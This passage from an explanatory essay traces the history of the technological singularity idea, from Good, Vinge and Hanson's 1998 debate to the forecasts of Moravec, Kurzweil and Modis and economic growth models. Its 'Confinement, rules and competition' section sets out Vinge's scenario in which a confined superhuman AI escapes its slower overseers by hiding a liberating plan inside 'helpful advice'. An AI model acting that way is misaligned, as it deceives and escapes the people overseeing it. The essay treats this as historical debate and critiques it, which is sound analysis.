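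A small change to the second equation removes the infinity. Suppose that each doubling of x makes the next one twice as hard, so that d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x. The equations then become dx/dt = Ac and dc/dt = Rx, and in the long run x and c grow only exponentially, at the rate √(AR), even though machines still help to design cheaper machines. Solomonoff's result, like Chalmers's third premise, depends on how fast the work gets harder as the designers get better.

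### Good's later doubts

Good moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and stayed there for the rest of his career. The evidence that he changed his mind comes from Barrat, who visited the university after Good's death. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. His former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy.

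Good later quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 essay and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

Barrat calls this a U-turn, and Good had changed his mind about the likely outcome. But he already saw the danger in 1959, when he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In 1962 he proposed putting a single machine under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. By 1998 he seems to have stopped believing that countries would cooperate in this way.

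## Why did Vernor Vinge call it a singularity?

Good's word "explosion" describes how fast machines would improve, but Vernor Vinge wanted a word for how little people could know about what came afterwards. Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University until 2000, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, and had published science fiction since 1965. He recalled in 2001 that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes this recollection and its earliest printed example, from a short column that Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983.

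Vinge predicted in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". More than twenty years later, Vinge (2005) explained the analogy in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, though nothing has to become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, so what lies beyond is harder to know. Vinge's singularity therefore doesn't depend on a growth equation, unlike the dates that von Foerster and Solomonoff calculated for reaching infinity.

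### The writer's problem

Vinge came to the idea through "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out in realistic detail what technology may do. They can do this as long as their characters think more or less as people do. The hero of Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, and a human author can imagine such a mind. But to write down what a far more intelligent character invents or decides, the author would have to think of it first.

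Vinge wrote in *Omni* that the problem already troubled some science-fiction writers. He said that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge found other ways around the problem in his novels. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), later collected in *Across Realtime*, the rest of humanity disappeared while the characters were isolated from time in devices called "bobbles". The Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, describes this central mystery. Because the survivors missed the event, Vinge didn't have to portray it. He explained in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) that *A Deepness in the Sky* is set thousands of years after progress in hardware and software has levelled off.

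A novelist's difficulty is weaker evidence about forecasting than it may seem, because a novelist has to decide what particular characters say and do, while a forecaster may only want to know whether people will survive or who will be in control.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge gave his fullest account at a NASA symposium in March 1993. There Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

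- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users
- connections between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Based on this trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years.

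Vinge's range is close to an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed with Moravec, which would put the hardware's arrival between 2002 and 2032. But Vinge also expected the software to involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. His range leaves little time for this delay unless the hardware arrived early.

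Vinge explained why progress would then speed up by comparing people with other animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can imagine what would happen and reject a bad idea without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a similar jump, and could create still more intelligent machines. The analogy works best for questions that a simulation can settle, because even a fast thinker has to wait for the result of a slow physical experiment.

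Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a person's that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of its own time. A strongly superhuman mind would be as far beyond a fast human mind as a human mind is beyond that dog's.

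The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity matters for the claim that the future is unknowable, because a person could follow the thoughts of a weakly superhuman mind, given enough time. Vinge therefore based his guesses about the world after the singularity on strong superhumanity. He expected minds that could exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and copy, merge, enlarge or shrink parts of themselves. Such minds might not have separate selves in the human sense, and he thought ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate selves, would no longer fit.

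### Confinement, rules and competition

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine and use their results safely. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked at home with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. Over a period of years, he argued, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

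The example assumes only weak superhumanity, so it doesn't rely on mysterious powers. But extra time helps the prisoner only if there is some message that would lead to escape if the masters acted on it, and that they would act on. The masters can read as few messages as they like and spend months checking each one. Confinement would depend on whether they could recognise a harmful plan inside useful advice, which the difference in speed alone doesn't determine.

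The other kind of control was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that protect people from robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous version. He didn't claim that such rules were impossible. His objection assumes that safety rules would greatly reduce the machine's ability, but he gave no evidence for how large the reduction would be.

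Vinge also thought competition would defeat any attempt to prevent the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country which forbade it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Even if every government feared the singularity, he wrote, progress towards it would continue. He drew this strong conclusion from the temptation to break a ban, without considering whether governments could inspect one another's work or enforce an agreement.

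Vinge still believed that people could influence how the singularity began. He recommended more work on "intelligence amplification", his term for the routes that improve people's abilities through computers and networks. For example, he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He thought amplification was probably an easier route than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had also hoped it would be safer, but one of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals could become a sinister elite. People also carry millions of years of evolved aggression, which a newly designed machine might lack.

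### Unpredictable in detail, or altogether?

Vinge told Kelly (1995), in the *Wired* interview *Singular Visionary*, that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The economist Robin Hanson wanted to test claims like this one, so he invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), and 13 did. After Vinge replied, anyone could join a two-week debate in September 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

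Vinge gave up the claim of literal unknowability early. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, posted on 7 September, Hanson (1998) reported that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he didn't mean "unknowable" literally. Nine days later, in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

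The programmer Hal Finney questioned the comparison behind the stronger claim, that people would understand superhuman minds no better than insects understand people. Finney wrote that insects may not understand anything, but their behaviour contains a simple model of the world that works fairly well on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them from collectors. Lice and cockroaches thrive among people without predicting anything about human society. People might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them.

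One can predict some of a mind's effects without following its thoughts, as with Deep Blue's victories. But Finney's example is a less reassuring guide to what people could do. Insects evolved their useful responses over a very long time, as those that responded badly died. People who met a new kind of mind would have no such history to draw on and would have to rely on theory.

Two months earlier, in *Re: The Singularity*, a participant on the list had stated the problem differently, pointing out that people in 1798 couldn't have predicted 1898, nor people in 1898 the world of 1998. On this reading, Vinge worried that people might be unable even to imagine the possibilities, which is a much stronger claim than that they can't tell which one will happen.

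Vinge's own advice makes sense only on the weaker claim, that people can't predict details, because they could then still compare broad outcomes and prefer some starting conditions to others. If they could predict nothing, they would have no reason to think intelligence amplification any better or worse than a secret military AI project. Vinge also made forecasts during the debate. He thought the most probable outcome was a very hard takeoff, meaning an extremely fast one, arising from networks of many small devices. The next most probable was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software.

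Hanson was disappointed by the retreat. He complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge wouldn't defend his dramatic opinions about timing. The complaint is partly fair, but the revised claim also implies that people might see the results of progress without being able to follow how anyone achieved them.

Damien Sullivan thought that this had already happened. He wrote that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that companies already act as superhuman intelligences that can make things too complex for any individual. But engineers can divide an aircraft into parts that someone does understand. A superhuman mind's inventions would be different if people could not divide them up in the same way.

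Much of the debate was about speed. Hanson read Vinge as saying that faster processors make progress faster. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the last century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to matter. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at the current rate, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

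Hanson thought Yudkowsky had come closest to a coherent argument for explosive growth with his series of ever-quicker doublings, which Chalmers later called a "speed explosion". But Hanson doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve the doubling time, and asked for figures on what had happened as their numbers grew. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series only to illustrate feedback. He added that, given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could probably create a superhuman AI within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He based the five-year estimate mainly on confidence in his own ability.

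Michael Lorrey suggested that "horizon" would be a better word. As people became more intelligent, they would see further ahead, so the point beyond which they understood nothing would keep receding. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see it this way. But he preferred "singularity" because the change would probably be as great as that from a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, to a human. "Horizon" also suggests that the same person makes the whole journey. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, where it is doubtful that the child is just an improved version of the embryo.

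### If the singularity does not happen

Vinge never regarded the singularity as certain. In the 1993 essay he described what people would see if it wasn't coming. A minority at the 1992 workshop had suggested that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, so the largest computers could be short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Even if hardware doubled in power every two years, closing that gap would take about 66 years. Vinge thought progress might stop long before that, because people would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design. Hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and computers would be impressive at tasks such as signal processing but would never "wake up".

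In his September 2005 talk, he moved the emphasis to software. He proposed, as a version of Murphy's law, that the effectiveness of software might increase only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to the software's effectiveness, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in what computers could do.

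In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) developed this into an imagined history of failure. As hardware improves, software projects that try to use it fail more and more spectacularly. Customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow their development, and Moore's law ends even though no physical limit is in sight. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly because it needs new generations of computers. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around asking where the singularity was.

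He described three futures that might follow. In the first, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns, and a war could destroy civilization in an afternoon. In the second, the population declines peacefully, living standards rise everywhere, and people have thousands of years to make sense of what they have discovered. In the third, which he found much more plausible than the second, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He recommended self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth as the best hope for long-term survival, but launch costs would first have to fall at least tenfold.

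In the talk, Vinge also returned to the strong language he had given up in 1998. He said that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and that long-term planning is therefore impractical if the singularity happens. So he planned for the possibility that it wouldn't, although he still considered it the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

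## How did forecasters arrive at dates such as 2029 and 2045?

Vinge based his range of 2005 to 2030 on the trend in computer hardware, and the best-known later dates come from a more explicit version of the same calculation. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain, and extends the falling price of computing to find the year when an affordable machine would reach that speed. The date for human-level AI then depends on how much longer the software takes to develop.

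### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec worked on computer vision, so he started from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job he could compare directly with that of a program. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), to match the retina.
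3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, to match the brain.
4. Machines with human abilities will make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say when their "brains" cost $1,000.
5. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. A $1,000 machine should therefore reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

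Step 3 is the least certain, because it assumes that a program can imitate the rest of the brain as efficiently as it imitates the retina. The estimate works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec admitted is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was counting on efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

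Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as Garry Kasparov. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to examine as many positions as Deep Blue did, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. That figure is therefore right if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called this plausible, but nobody had measured it, and a different fraction would have supported a different figure for the brain.

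The date is less sensitive to such errors than one might expect. Suppose that $1,000 bought 500 MIPS in 1998, which is roughly in line with Moravec's figures. A $1,000 machine then matches the brain in these years:

| Instructions per second to match the brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 2006 | 2009 | 2013 |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
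| 10^17 | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |

A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so it moves the date by ten years if computing power doubles every year and by twenty if it doubles every two years. The doubling time matters just as much, since Moravec's estimate gives dates 17 years apart depending on which of his three historical rates continues. A forecaster who assumes a $10 million machine instead of a $1,000 one gets a date about 13 doublings earlier.

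All of these changed in Moravec's own forecasts, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, later recalled.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | in about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | a supercomputer | in about 20 years |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
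| *Robot* (1998) | 10^14 | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. In *Robot* he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold. He also assumed a computer at a tenth of the price. Together these changes required nearly seven more doublings of computing power per dollar, but his forecast date hardly moved because the price of computing had started to fall faster.

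The arithmetic leaves out software. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because money was short and more researchers had to share it. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles along roads. He expected programs to learn most of their content from examples on large computers, after which the results could be copied into many robots.

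This is fair evidence that weak computers had held the programs back, but it doesn't show that powerful ones would be enough. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after he expected the hardware to be cheap.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Extending a price trend for thirty years requires a reason to think it will last. Ray Kurzweil offered one in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which introduced his "law of accelerating returns". *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. It argued that both speed up because they use the products of one stage to create the next, and that technology speeds up further because success attracts money.

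A technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Kurzweil argued that another technology then takes over, so a series of S-curves forms one continuing exponential. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century, which used electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits in turn. That speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year after that. He therefore expected Moore's law to end by 2019 without interrupting the trend, with three-dimensional circuits as the likely successor.

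Moravec had described how progress in chips can continue past an apparent limit. In the mid-1970s engineers published many articles warning that chips were near their limits, because their smallest features were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Possible solutions had existed in research laboratories for years. The industry funded their development when it needed them, and progress sped up.

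Kurzweil also gave a mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = c1 W

dW/dt = c2 V

where c1 and c2 are constants. Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c1 c2 W, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get something faster, Kurzweil added the amount spent on computing, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too, as N = c3 e^(c4 t), where e is now the constant 2.718. Then

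dW/dt = c2 N V = c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t) W

W = W0 exp[(c1 c2 c3/c4)(e^(c4 t) − 1)]

where W0 is the knowledge at the start. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The 2001 essay gets the solution wrong. It has V = Ca (Cb^(Cc t))^(Cd t), and multiplying out the powers leaves an exponent proportional to t², so the growth rate would rise only by the same amount each year. Kurzweil gave the correct form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

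The model's assumptions matter more than this slip. The second exponential comes entirely from assuming that spending grows exponentially, which the model doesn't explain. The equations also leave out researchers, human or artificial, so the curve doesn't change when machines reach the human level. Yet such a change is central when Kurzweil describes the Singularity in words. He writes that scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour.

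Kurzweil's model never reaches infinity, unlike Solomonoff's equations, so his Singularity is a nearly vertical stretch of a smooth curve. In the appendix he rejects hyperbolic growth because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the data fit a double exponential. He prefers dW/dt = W + W ln W, which Sandberg gives as an example of very fast but finite growth.

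The dates come from a formula that he fitted to the price data:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys. The formula gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time | Kurzweil's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years | |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years | |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years | |
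| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months | one human brain |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months | ten billion human brains |

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second in each connection. In 2005 he used 10^16, which he considered enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. He thought that simulating every neuron and connection in detail might take 10^19. Putting 10^19 into the formula moves the date only from 2023 to 2031. Kurzweil was right that large errors about the brain shift his dates by just a few years, provided that computing keeps getting cheaper at an ever faster rate.

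### What 2029 and 2045 refer to

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil expected researchers to have reverse-engineered the brain by 2029 and built an AI that can pass as human, and he had a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone would not produce human abilities. He expected much of the software to come from brain scans, eventually made by robots the size of blood cells travelling through the brain's capillaries. The hardware was due in 2023, which left about six years for the software, compared with Moravec's twenty.

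Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045 because he expects human intelligence to have increased a billionfold by then, as people merge with their machines. He describes the Singularity as a period of very rapid change, and in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* he agreed that it is not a discrete event. A smooth curve has no natural place for a date, so he had to date it by a chosen level of intelligence.

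His appendix contains enough figures to check this. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, as he said it already did, it buys a billion times as much as $1,000 does. A year's spending would therefore buy a billion times the capacity of the human race when $1,000 buys capacity equal to the human race's, which happens in 2049 according to the formula. In 2045, a year's spending would buy only about 24 million times the human race's capacity. To reach a billion times by 2045, spending would have to grow by almost 10% a year for four decades, to about $41 trillion a year.

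Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay from the University of Southern California, quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That is a much harder standard than passing as human, since a machine might pass in conversation but be unable to repair a roof. Kurzweil (2005), quoted in *So what is the singularity?*, predicted that machines would match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within 25 years. Because the standard has changed more than the date, people could agree on what machines can do and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

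### Modis on milestones and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, had studied acceleration before he reviewed Kurzweil's book. For a paper published in 2002, he combined thirteen lists of major events in the history of the universe, including his own, into a set of "canonical milestones". The milestones get closer together towards the present, and Kurzweil used them as evidence for his law. But Modis fitted a logistic curve to them and concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*.

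A logistic curve is an S-curve with the equation

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M)

where M is the ceiling. While x is small the bracket is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. Change is fastest when x reaches half of M, and slows after that. Data from the early part of the curve can therefore fit both readings, although they imply very different futures. On the exponential reading, Modis pointed out, the single year 2025 should bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. On the logistic reading, the baby boomers will have lived through more change than anyone before or after them.

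In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accused Kurzweil of neglecting precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty. The charge is fair for Kurzweil's "rate of progress". Kurzweil wrote that this rate doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. But progress in general has no unit, and lists of milestones don't supply one. People know more about recent events and may list more of them, which would make history seem to accelerate even if it didn't. The same bias would distort Modis's logistic curve, since he fitted it to the same lists. Calculations per dollar do have a unit, so this objection doesn't apply to Kurzweil's hardware forecast.

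Kurzweil replies that when one logistic curve, or S-curve, ends, a new one begins. Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, accepted that S-curves follow one another but said that periods of slow growth separate them. Kurzweil's charts of communications technology do show growth leveling off between S-curves. In his computing data, however, doubling times became shorter across four changes of technology, so any lulls must have been brief.

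Two decades after the 2002 paper, Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, compared the two curves with events. The exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The logistic put the next one around 2033, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones are weak evidence against the exponential, because it is hard to judge within a few years whether an event ranks among the great events of cosmic history. His 2033 is only four years after Kurzweil's 2029. The two men disagree far more about what happens afterward, because Modis expects later milestones to be further and further apart.

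### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the Singularity would not arrive by 2045. They accepted that computers might keep improving, but said that running existing software faster would not be enough. Better software would, in their view, require an understanding of human cognition, which science had only begun to develop. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reproduces long passages from their article and from Kurzweil's reply.

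AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides the argument into three possible sources of the software: a scientific understanding of the brain, a duplicate of a brain, or an equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought each unlikely by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, and he saw no sign that it was accelerating exponentially. Even a perfect scan would be useless unless researchers knew how the scanned parts behave. AI research seemed to him far from building an equivalent. Allen and Greaves also described a "complexity brake", which slows research because each discovery about the brain gives scientists more to explain. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find between neurons.

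Allen wrote that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, and compared the law to those of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Individual inventions are similarly unpredictable, he said, but the price of computing follows a steady path. The comparison overstates his case, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of its molecules, while Kurzweil's evidence that a new technology will arrive in time is that one did on four earlier occasions.

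He replied more specifically to the complexity brake, arguing that the brain must consist of a limited number of patterns repeated many times, and that researchers need to understand only those patterns. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, but its design is in the genome, which he estimated holds only 30 to 100 million bytes without the repetition. Experience adds far more information, but machines can learn from experience too.

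This answers the claim that every part of the brain is unique, but a short description can still be very hard to discover or understand. A genome also works inside a living cell, whose machinery is not included in the byte count. Kurzweil had a stronger argument when he said that much AI had progressed without much insight into how the brain performs similar functions. Most later advances also came this way, from training large artificial neural networks on data, so slow progress in neuroscience did not have to slow AI. Allen thought that AI research had a complexity brake of its own, but AI Impacts found that he gave too little support to settle the matter, because he offered no measure of how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go.

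Kurzweil's equations give slower growth if new knowledge becomes harder to find in proportion to what is already known. In that case dW/dt = c2 N V/W, where W is knowledge, V is computing power and N is spending on computers. Since V = c1 W, this simplifies to dW/dt = c1 c2 N. Knowledge and computing power then grow at a rate proportional to spending, so if spending stays constant, growth is linear instead of exponential.

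## How did economists come to model a singularity?

Economists who study growth over thousands of years started with inventors, whom Kurzweil's equations leave out. Their simple theory of where ideas come from produced the same kind of runaway curve as his. They asked only later what happens when machines do the inventing.

### Population and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic basis for the hyperbola behind the 1960 "doomsday" date. Inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. The growth rate of technology is then gp, where p is the population and g is the research productivity of each person.

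Kremer added Malthus's assumption that population rises until income per head is back at subsistence. Output from a fixed amount of land is Ap^α, where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per head is therefore Ap^(α−1), and if it stays constant, p must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A. The growth rate of population is then

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth with e = 1.

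Kremer compared the size of the world population with its growth rate over 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. The growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. Extending that line from the 1990 population of 5.3 billion gives an infinite population in about 2026, the same year as in the 1960 paper, though actual growth had already fallen below the line.

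The melting of the ice age glaciers provided another test. Rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By 1500, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology. The Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and bone needles, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Chance alone would put the four inhabited regions in this order one time in 24. The result is suggestive, but four regions is a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. Kremer's simple equation also predicts only about a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas.

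Kremer considered a more general equation, which the economist Charles Jones had proposed:

dA/dt = gpA^φ

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. When φ = 1, the equation is Kremer's simple version. When φ is below 1, a constant number of researchers improves technology by a smaller percentage each year, and technology can grow at a steady rate only if the population grows too. For example, if φ = 0.5 and the population grows at 1% a year, technology grows at 2% a year. The same equation can therefore produce accelerating growth in the past, when better technology led to more people, and steady growth in modern economies, where better technology doesn't have that effect.

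### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) interpreted the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by abrupt changes. In the May 2000 revision, he fitted two models to estimates of world output over two million years. One adds exponential curves together, and the other, which he preferred, combines them with a formula that allows a transition to be sudden or gradual.

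| Period | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Transition | none needed | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

Both models had an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004.

In Hanson's preferred model, the economy doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 145 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another speed-up in this range would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson estimated when this would happen by assuming that each mode of growth lasts for a similar number of doublings. Comparisons with foraging and farming gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed. A comparison with the earlier growth of animal brains gave 2072.

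Two or three earlier transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the projection depends heavily on the choice of model. The simple sum gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years, while Hanson's original 1998 projection had a median of one to two years. His preferred model also did worse than the simple sum when he tested both on data up to 1900. It implied that the economy would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, and the simple sum implied 35-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold. A doubling time of 6.3 years also means growth of 11% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

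Hanson later gave a popular account in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He took the economy's observed doubling time of 15 years, assumed a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and concluded that the economy would double every week to every month, though his figures give three weeks to three months.

### Labour that a factory can make

A pattern in old data doesn't explain how an economy could double in a month. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (June 1998) had doubted that any single technology could bring this about, because production needs many inputs at once and whichever improves most slowly becomes a bottleneck. Even free electricity generation would make little difference at first, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery.

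Labour is the obvious exception, since almost everything requires it. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. In a model from September 1998, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what would happen if people could manufacture it. Output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Labour is the sum of H, human work, and U, the work of machines that can replace people. While such machines are expensive, U is zero and L grows only as fast as the population. Once they are cheap enough to earn back their cost, investors build as many as they can profitably use.

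Let a be the growth rate of general technology, h that of the human population and c the rate at which computers get cheaper. Before the change, the growth rate of output is

(a + αh + γc)/(1 − β − γ)

Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with a = 1% and h = 1.5%. Computers halve in price every two years, so c is about 35%. This gives growth of 4.3% a year. When machines take over, labour becomes another kind of computer, so α drops out and γ rises to 0.27. The growth rate becomes

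(1% + 0.27 × 35%)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

and the economy doubles every 18 months. The machines needn't be more intelligent than people or get any more intelligent, so this is explosive growth without an intelligence explosion.

*Economic growth given machine intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) kept the sequence in which human wages first rise, because computers make the remaining human work more valuable, and then fall as fast as computer prices. People could still become very rich if they owned enough of the capital, but most could not live on their wages.

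Hanson called the 45% conservative because technology in this model improves at a fixed rate, however fast the economy grows. He also tried a version in which producing more makes technology improve faster. In that version, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. A model so sensitive to such a small change is hard to trust much, and Hanson didn't rely on it.

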